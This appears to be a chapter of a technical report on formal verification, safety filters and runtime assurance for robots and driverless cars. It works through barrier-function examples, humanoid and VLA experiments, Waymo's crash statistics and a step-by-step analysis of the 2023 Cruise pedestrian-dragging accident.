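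*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to verify a neural network for a small camera-guided vehicle on a Lego road. The network had 234,136 parameters and located the centre of the track in a 112 × 112 pixel greyscale image. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had won recent competitions, needed modification for this task because it is mainly for networks that classify images. The researchers ran four other verifiers through a common interface, but three returned errors and one returned "unknown".

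A fifth tool did return bounds. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, the network's prediction for the horizontal position of the track centre lay between pixels 9 and 107. With changes of 0.01, it lay between 1 and 112, so the tool had proved only that the predicted centre was within the image. The true range may be much smaller, but the tool couldn't prove it. Training the network to satisfy the requirement made it more robust in tests but did not noticeably tighten these bounds.

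In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered a robot arm whose fixed camera has shifted by up to 1 mm along each axis and turned by up to 1° about each axis. Their policy has a large image encoder and a small network that turns 32 numbers from the encoder into ten actions. They avoided the hardest part of the problem by computing enclosing sets only for the small network. They left the encoder unchanged and trained the small network to keep those sets narrow.

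These sets give a proof about the small network, but not about how far a camera shift can move the 32 numbers. The researchers estimated this from examples, and the estimate covered all the shifts in 76% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the random seed. For the final guarantee, they therefore used conformal prediction, the method that many failure monitors use to set their alarm thresholds. They drew 200 starting situations, each with a random camera shift, and recorded the largest resulting change in any action for each one. They used these values to calculate an upper limit on the change. A new case drawn in the same way has at least a 99% probability of staying within that limit.

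In the main task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, the median limit over three training seeds was 0.111 in the robot's action units, compared with 0.191 for ordinary training on the same data. The policies still succeeded in at least 85% of simulated runs, with and without camera shifts.

This statistical guarantee covers how much the actions change, not whether the robot finishes safely. The researchers measured the changes at 16 recorded states per starting situation and held the robot and the scene fixed each time. They did not follow the effect of one altered action on the next observation, so the guarantee excludes errors that accumulate over a run. The method also kept performance high on only some of the ten tasks tested. The policy reached the 85% mark on three, and the comparison policy reached it on one.

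### How large a network, and for how long

Two annual competitions track what verifiers can do. VNN-COMP compares tools that check networks in isolation, as in the one-step Turtlebot queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of test problems. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the tools are compared on scalability and speed. The organisers run every tool on the same hardware, which makes the results comparable. But a tool that does well on the standard problems may still fail on a particular robot's network, as happened with the Lego road.

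The other, smaller competition covers networks that control a physical system in a closed loop. Four tools attempted its 12 problems in 2026, down from five the year before. Manganaris and colleagues report that these methods have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars, because they need a very accurate model without randomness. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks of a simple type, and work on the transformer and diffusion networks used in modern robot policies has only begun.

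The difficulty of verifying a controller depends on the number of inputs, the length of the run and the physics as well as the size of the network, so these studies don't establish a single size limit. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a large network whose output changes smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, erratic one. The largest controller they verified has about 19,500 parameters, and the proof covers seven seconds. OpenVLA has roughly 360,000 times as many parameters and takes camera images as input. Developers who want a proof for a robot with a policy that large usually look for a much smaller part of the system to verify.

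## Safety filters and small verified modules

The braking rule from the section on theory is a simple safety filter. Its proof depends only on the rule and the brakes, so it would still hold for a policy with seven billion parameters. With filters, developers can therefore avoid the size limits of verification by leaving the large policy unverified and proving properties of a small component that can override it.

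*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a scheme for replacing rejected actions. The robot stays safe if it starts in a set of states that the fallback can keep it in, and if the filter rejects every action that fails the check.

### A barrier function for the braking robot

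The earlier rule had only two responses, to accept the action or to brake fully. With a control barrier function, the filter can start braking gently in advance. The function, h, is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the braking robot,

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking, 0.5 m/s². So h is the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on.

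Let u be the acceleration, which is negative when the robot brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − v·u/a

The filter allows only accelerations for which ḣ ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. The margin may then shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. It stays above h(0)·e^(−γt), which is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set. Solving for u gives

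u ≤ a · (γh/v − 1)

For a robot moving at 1 m/s with γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | +0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.9 m | −0.1 m | −0.55 m/s² |

The filter chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the policy's output. At 2 m, it would replace +0.3 with 0 and leave −0.1 unchanged. For a robot with many joints, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

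The proof requires that a permitted action always exists. Here it does, because the limit never falls below −0.5 m/s² while h is zero or positive, so full braking is always allowed. The distance d alone would fail this requirement as a barrier function, because it shrinks at rate v regardless of acceleration, and braking when d reaches zero is too late. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) addresses the same problem in cars by using a different function with its own safe set.

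*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the general theorem. If h meets the condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the limit keeps the robot in the safe set, and brings it back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. Limited brakes can prevent this return. In the last row of the table, the robot is at 0.9 m and would have to brake at 0.55 m/s², which it can't do.

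The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas a computer updates its commands in steps. Suppose γ is 20 per second, the robot moves at 1 m/s with h = 0.04 m, and the filter runs ten times a second. The filter permits an acceleration of −0.1 m/s², and a tenth of a second later h is −0.04 m. A smaller γ or a faster filter keeps h from becoming negative.

### Reachability filters, shields and Simplex

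Guessing a good h is hard for most robots. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one instead. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the rule as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

where ℓ(s) measures how far state s is from failure. V(s) is then the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on, and a negative value means that it is in a dead end or has already failed. For the braking robot, V works out to d − v²/(2a), the same as h. The filter can leave the policy alone until V is about to become negative, then switch to the best escape action. This interferes as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the robot may move erratically if the policy keeps pushing it back to the boundary.

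The computation needs a table of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the table has 10,000 entries for the braking robot and ten billion for a car described by five variables. For robots with many more variables, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network to approximate V. The approximation can be wrong near the boundary, where the filter relies on it most, so the filter has no proof until someone verifies the approximation.

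Shields apply the same reasoning to rules in temporal logic. The designers write the specification and a simplified model of the environment, and a program treats the two as a game between the robot and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the robot has a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does.

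Suppose a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each move uses one unit of charge. The robot has 10 units left. The charger is 4 moves away by the corridor, or 9 by a detour if somebody closes the corridor door. One more move outward would leave the robot with 9 units and a possible return trip of 10, so the shield forbids it. This is a true multistep guarantee, but it fails if somebody also closes the detour, because the model didn't include that possibility.

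In the Simplex design, a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simple, verified backup. The earlier braking rule is a small example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a larger one, the aircraft system Auto GCAS, which avoids collisions with the ground by using a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. The module has to switch while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this by shrinking the set of recoverable states by the largest possible change in one time step. The braking robot, accelerating from 1 m/s at 0.5 m/s², loses about 0.2 m of margin in a tenth of a second, so its module should switch while h is still slightly above 0.2 m.

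In the traditional design, the backup then keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to the neural controller, and it retrains that controller after a dangerous output. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks made during operation can remove the need for a verified backup. They use neural networks for both the main controller and the backup in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft.

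Each of these methods makes its own demands on the designers' knowledge of the robot:

| Method | Dynamics | Sensing | Available actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | equations of motion, with bounds on their error | all variables in h, at every update | some action always satisfies the limit |
| Reachability filter | a model accurate enough to predict the best escape | the full state used in V | known limits on every actuator |
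| Logic-based shield | a simplified model that includes everything the environment may do | the correct discrete state, such as "door closed" | at least one safe action in every winning state |
| Simplex | a model of the robot under the backup controller | enough to tell whether the state is still recoverable | the backup can take over within one time step |

None of them makes the robot finish its task.

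### A humanoid with a filter

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, put a barrier-function filter on two physical robots. The filter takes the joint torques that a learned policy outputs and finds the closest motion that respects limits on joint position, speed and torque and avoids self-collision.

The first robot was a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints, running a publicly available reaching policy that had no safety training. In ordinary use, the filter made no measurable difference to the motion. When the researchers started the arm in a pose the policy had not been trained on, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and the hardware shut down. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits. The claim in the paper's abstract that the filter fully eliminated violations is true of this test, but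 the test used only one changed starting pose.

The second robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, walked with a policy whose training had penalised violations by cutting runs short. The researchers tried two versions of the filter for about a minute each. One version stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques would cause. The table gives violations per second on the physical robot.

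| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better version, but almost all of the reduction came from torque. Torque is easier to limit than joint speed because the filter sets torque directly, while joint speed depends on how the robot responds. The better version reduced joint-speed violations by about a quarter, and the other version increased them by about a quarter. Each version was tested for only one minute of walking, so either change could be due to chance. The comparison with safety training is also imperfect because that training covered torque and position limits but not joint speed.

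The method had violations despite its proof because the proof assumes that the joints accelerate as planned. In simulation, where they did, neither version had any violations. The physical H1's weight differed from that of its official model by over 8 kg, or more than 10%, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. The filter also estimates outside forces from the robot's motion, and this estimate lags when a foot hits the ground.

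The paper includes a second, weaker theorem for this situation. Let h now be the difference between a joint's speed limit and its speed, let λ be the filter's constant (the γ of the braking example), and let δ be the largest error in acceleration. Then

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

In the long run, a joint may therefore exceed its limit by up to δ/λ. With δ = 5 rad/s² and λ = 20 per second, for example, the excess could reach 0.25 rad/s. So the violations on the H1 don't contradict the theory. But getting a numerical bound from the weaker theorem requires measuring δ on the robot, including when its feet land.

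Sometimes the limits conflict, leaving no permitted action. In simulated walking over uneven ground, this happened at rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the other version. The robot then either damped its joints or returned to the policy's own commands with the torques capped. Neither theorem applied in these cases.

A further simulation shows that enforcing joint limits does not necessarily prevent falls. The researchers commanded a version of the policy to walk fast on flat ground, 200 times for each controller. Without the filter, every run ended in a joint-limit violation or a self-collision, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With it, no run violated a limit, but every run ended in a fall, after a median of 2.96 or 3.10 seconds. The constraints did not require the robot to stay upright. The unfiltered policy stayed upright about as long when violations didn't end the run,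 so the filter doesn't seem to have helped with balance.

### A large policy with a small safety module

The filters described so far sit outside the policy. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the policy itself into two parts, in a design called FEARL. A large controller, which can be a VLA, processes the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module. The safety module also receives readings from a safety sensor such as a lidar, and it chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 neurons, about the size of the Turtlebot's network.

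The requirements forbid the module from choosing certain actions when the sensor readings lie in a certain region, whatever summary the large controller passes on. If the module meets these requirements for every possible summary, a hallucination in the VLA can send the robot to the wrong room but can't make it choose a forbidden action. Because the summary is bounded, a verifier has a finite range to cover.

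The verifier certifies part of the module's input range before deployment. In the certified part, the robot executes the module's action directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation on three kinds of task, one of them with two controllers.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | With shield | Violations without shield | With shield |
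|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

The large controller could still perform its task through such a narrow channel, which was not obvious in advance. The shield reduced performance by varying amounts. With the VLA, it replaced only 1.13% of actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

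The team then ran a variant of the indoor policy on a physical Stretch robot. The robot collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%) without the shield and in none of 18 runs with it. The success rate was 61.1% with and without the shield. The shield probably helped, because if it made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance that all five collisions fell among the unshielded runs. By the formula for repeated trials, 18 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

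### What the certificate covers

Each of FEARL's rules concerns a single step. For example, one of the indoor rules forbids driving forward when the three central lidar beams all measure 20 cm or less. The robot moves at most about 6 cm per step, so rules like this may be enough to prevent collisions over a whole run. But proving this would require an invariance argument like the one for the braking robot, and the paper doesn't give one.

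Such an argument would expose gaps in the list of rules. The 11 beams are 18° apart, so at 20 cm there are 6 cm between neighbours. Each rule applies only when at least two beams detect something close, so a thin chair leg that blocks only one may not trigger any rule. The rules can also forbid all three of the robot's actions at once. When the robot faces a flat wall 16 cm from the lidar, one rule forbids turning left, another forbids turning right, and both forbid driving forward. The robot may never get that close in practice, but a formal guarantee would require proof of that.

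The word "certified" also needs care. The verifier, ε-ProVe, doesn't analyse the network as a formula, as Marabou does. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe how it works:

1. Draw n random inputs from a region and run the network on each.
2. If all n outputs are acceptable, mark the region as safe. If all are unacceptable, mark it as unsafe.
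3. Otherwise, cut the region in half and repeat with each half, down to a minimum size.

This is the same calculation as for a robot that passes n trials without a failure, applied to inputs instead of runs. If 0.5% of a region is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random samples all miss the unsafe part is 0.995^3500, or about one in 40 million. Because the certificate covers many regions at once, Corsi and colleagues claim a lower overall confidence, 99.99%, that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. The certificate is a statistical guarantee in this report's terms.

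The guarantee is also about volume, and robots don't spread their time evenly over all possible inputs. The custom indoor module has 23 inputs. If each stayed within half of its range, the robot would spend all its time in about one eight-millionth of the volume, and an unsafe 0.5% could contain that entire region. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on violations during use, but it multiplies the 0.5% by the highest concentration of the robot's time in any part of the input range. In this example that factor is about eight million, so the bound is far above 100%.

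The figures for the physical robot are inconsistent. The paper reports 100 samples per region and 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% is unsafe. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, a region that is 0.5% unsafe has a 61% chance of passing a 100-sample test, and reaching the stated confidence would take about 740 samples even for a single region. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the certificate is much weaker than reported.

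A simpler design would avoid most of this by having the shield check every action, not only those outside the certified regions, since checking a handful of lidar rules takes almost no time. The robot would then never execute a forbidden action while a permitted one existed, and no sampling would be needed to guarantee this. The certificate would still be useful for estimating how often the shield might have to interfere. The selective shield makes more sense for rules that are slow to check.

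Both designs depend on accurate sensor readings. When a lidar beam returns no valid reading, the Stretch's software records the maximum range of 3 m. A glass door or a shiny cabinet could therefore look like open floor, the same fault that made the verified racing cars fail.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

All the specifications in this section are about distances, speeds, torques or battery charge. The main objection to formal guarantees for general-purpose robots is that the requirements people care about most aren't about physical quantities like these. Manganaris and colleagues begin their account of formal methods by noting that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous, and that a formal model is the first step towards removing the ambiguity.

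"Do not harm the patient" is hard to define formally. An engineer can limit the force that a surgical robot applies, but surgery involves cutting the patient, and whether a particular cut is harmful depends on the diagnosis, on what lies under the tissue and perhaps on how the patient is doing a month later. "Tidy the kitchen" is easy to define, but the definition can easily be wrong. If tidy means that nothing is left on the worktop, a robot can comply by sweeping everything into the bin.

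One reply is to specify only part of the task. A proof that a kitchen robot never presses on a person with more than a certain force is useful even if the robot's tidying relies on heuristic methods. Corsi and colleagues take this position, but acknowledge that it leaves out hazards a robot must recognise from images, such as a glass placed near the edge of a table. They leave those hazards, and rules about sequences of actions, to future work.

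Another reply is to start from rules that people have already written. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to translate laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's actions. Given a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, for example, the model should produce a check that blocks pouring one into a container holding the other. In 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, the translated rules caught 41 of the unsafe cases. Checks built from correct, human-made translations caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that the system's 15 types of rule could not express, such as a reaction that gives off heat. Better translation would therefore have closed less than half of the gap to full detection, and closing the rest would have required extending the rule language. The human-made translations also stopped the robot in 4 of the 30 safe scenarios.

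These results come from a simulator that always supplies the correct contents of each beaker. A robot in a real laboratory would have to identify the contents itself, and the rule could fail if the robot got them wrong.

A third approach lets a network learn what counts as failure, instead of having people write the rule. Reachability in latent space is a step in this direction. It uses a compressed description of the scene that a network learns from data, and it could cover hazards other than collisions. But a proof would be about the learned description, so someone would still have to show that the description matches what people mean by a spill or an injury.

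### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the same ideas to advanced AI systems in general. Each system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The braking robot has all three on a small scale, in its equation of motion, the condition h ≥ 0 and the induction proof.

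Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this does not scale to the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and connecting them to reality requires a model and measurements of the starting conditions. For the threats that worry people most, he expects these models and measurements to support rough approximations over short periods at most.

*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues that the guarantees can be probabilistic and hold relative to a stated model, without claiming certainty about the world. It adds that developers can begin with narrow applications where good models and specifications are within reach.

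The robot experiments give some support to both sides. Joint limits on a humanoid are a very favourable case for formal guarantees, since the mechanics are known and the specification fits on a page, but the model was still wrong about the robot's weight. However, the researchers could trace the remaining violations to an assumption they had written down, which is hard to do with a policy that has only scored well in tests. We can learn little from either observation about a requirement like "do not harm the patient", because it lacks a specification and a better model of the robot would not provide one.

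More recent work on robots has mostly settled for the narrower aim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems as out of reach for now. It proposes placing these systems within a Simplex design, with a verified controller and monitors that use both testing and proofs. Engineers using this design would still have to decide which state counts as safe when a robot is halfway through lifting a patient.

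## Deployed robots, accident investigations and certification

A robot in daily use meets people, weather and faults that nobody selected for a test. Driverless cars have by far the longest public record of such use. They rely on trained networks to interpret sensor data and predict how other road users will move.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

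| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The published figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, almost 9, would be about 85% fewer than for human drivers.

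Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. They made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human drivers look better than they are.

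The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of this reportable kind per mile than human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

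Waymo's own comparison for San Francisco shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so both figures may be correct, but they show how much the advantage depends on what each study counts.

In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs lists further limits of the IIHS comparison. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the results don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low-speed crashes are usually less severe.

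It is still unknown whether the cars cause fewer deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to tell. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in their calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data*, a newspaper article about the Phoenix fleet, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

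Waymo also sensibly avoids roads that its cars can't yet handle, so its crash rate describes only the roads it has chosen. None of its current cities gets much snow, for example, and in May 2026 it suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

Many versions of the software also contributed to the 271.3 million miles. Even with no serious crashes, a new version would need about 14 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is no higher than the human rate. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence fairly quickly, but with passengers on board.

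The cars can also ask a remote employee for information in unusual situations, so the low crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together.

### Robots that handle objects

No comparable record exists for robots that fold, pack or assemble things. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that companies already use robots commercially for delivery, inspection and transport, while most tasks that require handling objects remain in the laboratory. One reason is that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course without harm, but it cannot pick up a glass if its gripper is 10 cm off.

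The main exception is warehouse picking, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows products, works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. This is an informed estimate, not a measurement that others can check.

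DYNA Robotics has some of the best evidence of reliability in folding laundry. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention and with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and all but about 2,000 (1%) met the quality standard. This is strong evidence about towels, which are all much the same shape. A household robot would also have to fold harder items such as jeans, and Physical Intelligence's success rate fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on such items.

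Less evidence is available for humanoid robots. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Rivière and Denain conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best design for industrial work.

People watch many deployed robots through cameras and take control when necessary. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reports a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If this is the share of time without human control, someone controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At Weave, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, remote specialists step in to make garments presentable. Adding Weave's data to the model's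 pretraining halved interventions per load.

Remote help can make a robot look much more reliable than its policy is. Suppose a policy packs 95% of orders correctly and remote staff rescue nine out of ten of the rest. The customer then receives 99.5% of orders correctly packed. That is the right figure for the customer, but the 95% figure is needed to judge how the robot would behave if the connection failed or if one employee had to look after 50 robots.

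Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required remote control. Robots doing this kind of work can usually wait for a person to connect, but in traffic a delay of a few seconds may be too long.

### The Cruise accident, step by step

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and released a partly redacted version of Exponent's technical report in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the scattered details into a single timeline.

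The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the pedestrian started crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The table shows what the software inferred at each stage, with times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | What the software had inferred |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | She crosses the car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | She will have left the lane before the car arrives |
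| −4.8 s | Her predicted path and the Nissan's now meet | Neither will enter the car's lane |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Neither will enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | No reliable position for her |
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer right | Something is in the way |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Something has hit the side of the car |
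| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath | This is not an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | The car should move to the outermost lane |
| 5.8 s | The car begins its final stop | The wheel speeds don't match, so the car may have a fault |
| 8.8 s | The car stops after about 6 m | The car may have a fault |

The first inference was correct, since she did leave the lane in time. Koopman still considers accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing inconsistent with California's traffic rules. A slower car would also have had more time to react to what happened next.

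The second was wrong because the software didn't account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for them were consistent with a collision. After the impact, it tracked her only intermittently, so when she landed in front of the self-driving car, the car braked for an unidentified object.

The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to decide where the car had been hit. The lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It therefore triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop it would have used for a frontal collision.

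The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. The car would probably have stayed there if either the software had identified a frontal collision or the map had been correct.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed this, because after a collision the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, though its response also depended on where the object was. Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The car carried out a manoeuvre intended to make it safer after a collision, but in this situation any movement was dangerous.

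### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent writes in its summary that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman, citing a later page of the same report, writes that the car could have avoided all contact by braking when she entered its lane.

The stopping-distance formula for the braking robot, v²/(2a), can help show whether the car could have stopped in time. When the pedestrian landed, the car was moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) and was 6.6 m from her. To stop in time, it had to slow down at about 5.2 m/s² with instant braking, or 6.9 m/s² with a 0.2-second delay. Most cars can manage about 8 m/s² on a dry road. If the car had started braking when the Nissan hit her, it would have had more than 20 m to stop and needed only about 6 m at 5 m/s².

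The arithmetic supports Koopman, but in the first case the car would have had to react almost immediately, and in the second the software would have had to treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake. According to Exponent, the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

### Monitors, trials and proofs in the Cruise case

The dragging is less disputed. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

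A monitor designed to detect vehicle faults stopped the car about four seconds after it started moving again. The monitor compared the speeds of the wheels, which differed because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). A monitor for trapped people could have reacted sooner, because her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

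Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. A search in simulation might have found it, but only if the simulator modeled one vehicle throwing a person in front of another and the lidar's blind spots near the car. Some Cruise employees described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as an "insane hypothetical", so it seems unlikely that they would have simulated it.

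A formal proof that the car never hits a pedestrian would have needed a limit on how people move. If the designers had based this limit on walking and running, the proof would not have covered someone thrown by a car. A proof about the dragging could have been much simpler. It could have used the rule

*always*: after contact with anything other than a vehicle, stay stopped *until* a person confirms that nobody is under or against the car.

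This rule is a multistep safety property that depends only on whether a collision occurred, which the software had detected, and on the type of object, which the software would have treated as a person. It doesn't depend on the pedestrian's position, which the software had wrong. Engineers could therefore verify that the brakes stay on without analysing any neural network, although the proof would still assume that the car detects every such collision.

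Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, who could have given the confirmation, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for them, or that Cruise should have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

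A car that stays where it is may also cause harm by blocking an ambulance, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed emergency services. Designers might therefore have good reasons to let a car leave the road after a minor collision. They would have to decide which collisions are minor, and in this case the software wrongly treated the collision as minor.

### Recalls and missing reports

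On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect was that a car could try to pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary. A recall of this kind generally involves updating the software across the whole fleet. The update can remove a fault from every car within days, but it also means that the existing crash record comes from an earlier version of the system.

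Outsiders initially depended on Cruise for the facts of the accident, and the first public account was incomplete. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Managers tried to show regulators the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and found no proof of intent to deceive. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

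In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus while children might be getting on or off. The school district in Austin had reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The cars hadn't hit any of the children, so this dangerous behavior would not have affected a comparison of injury crashes.

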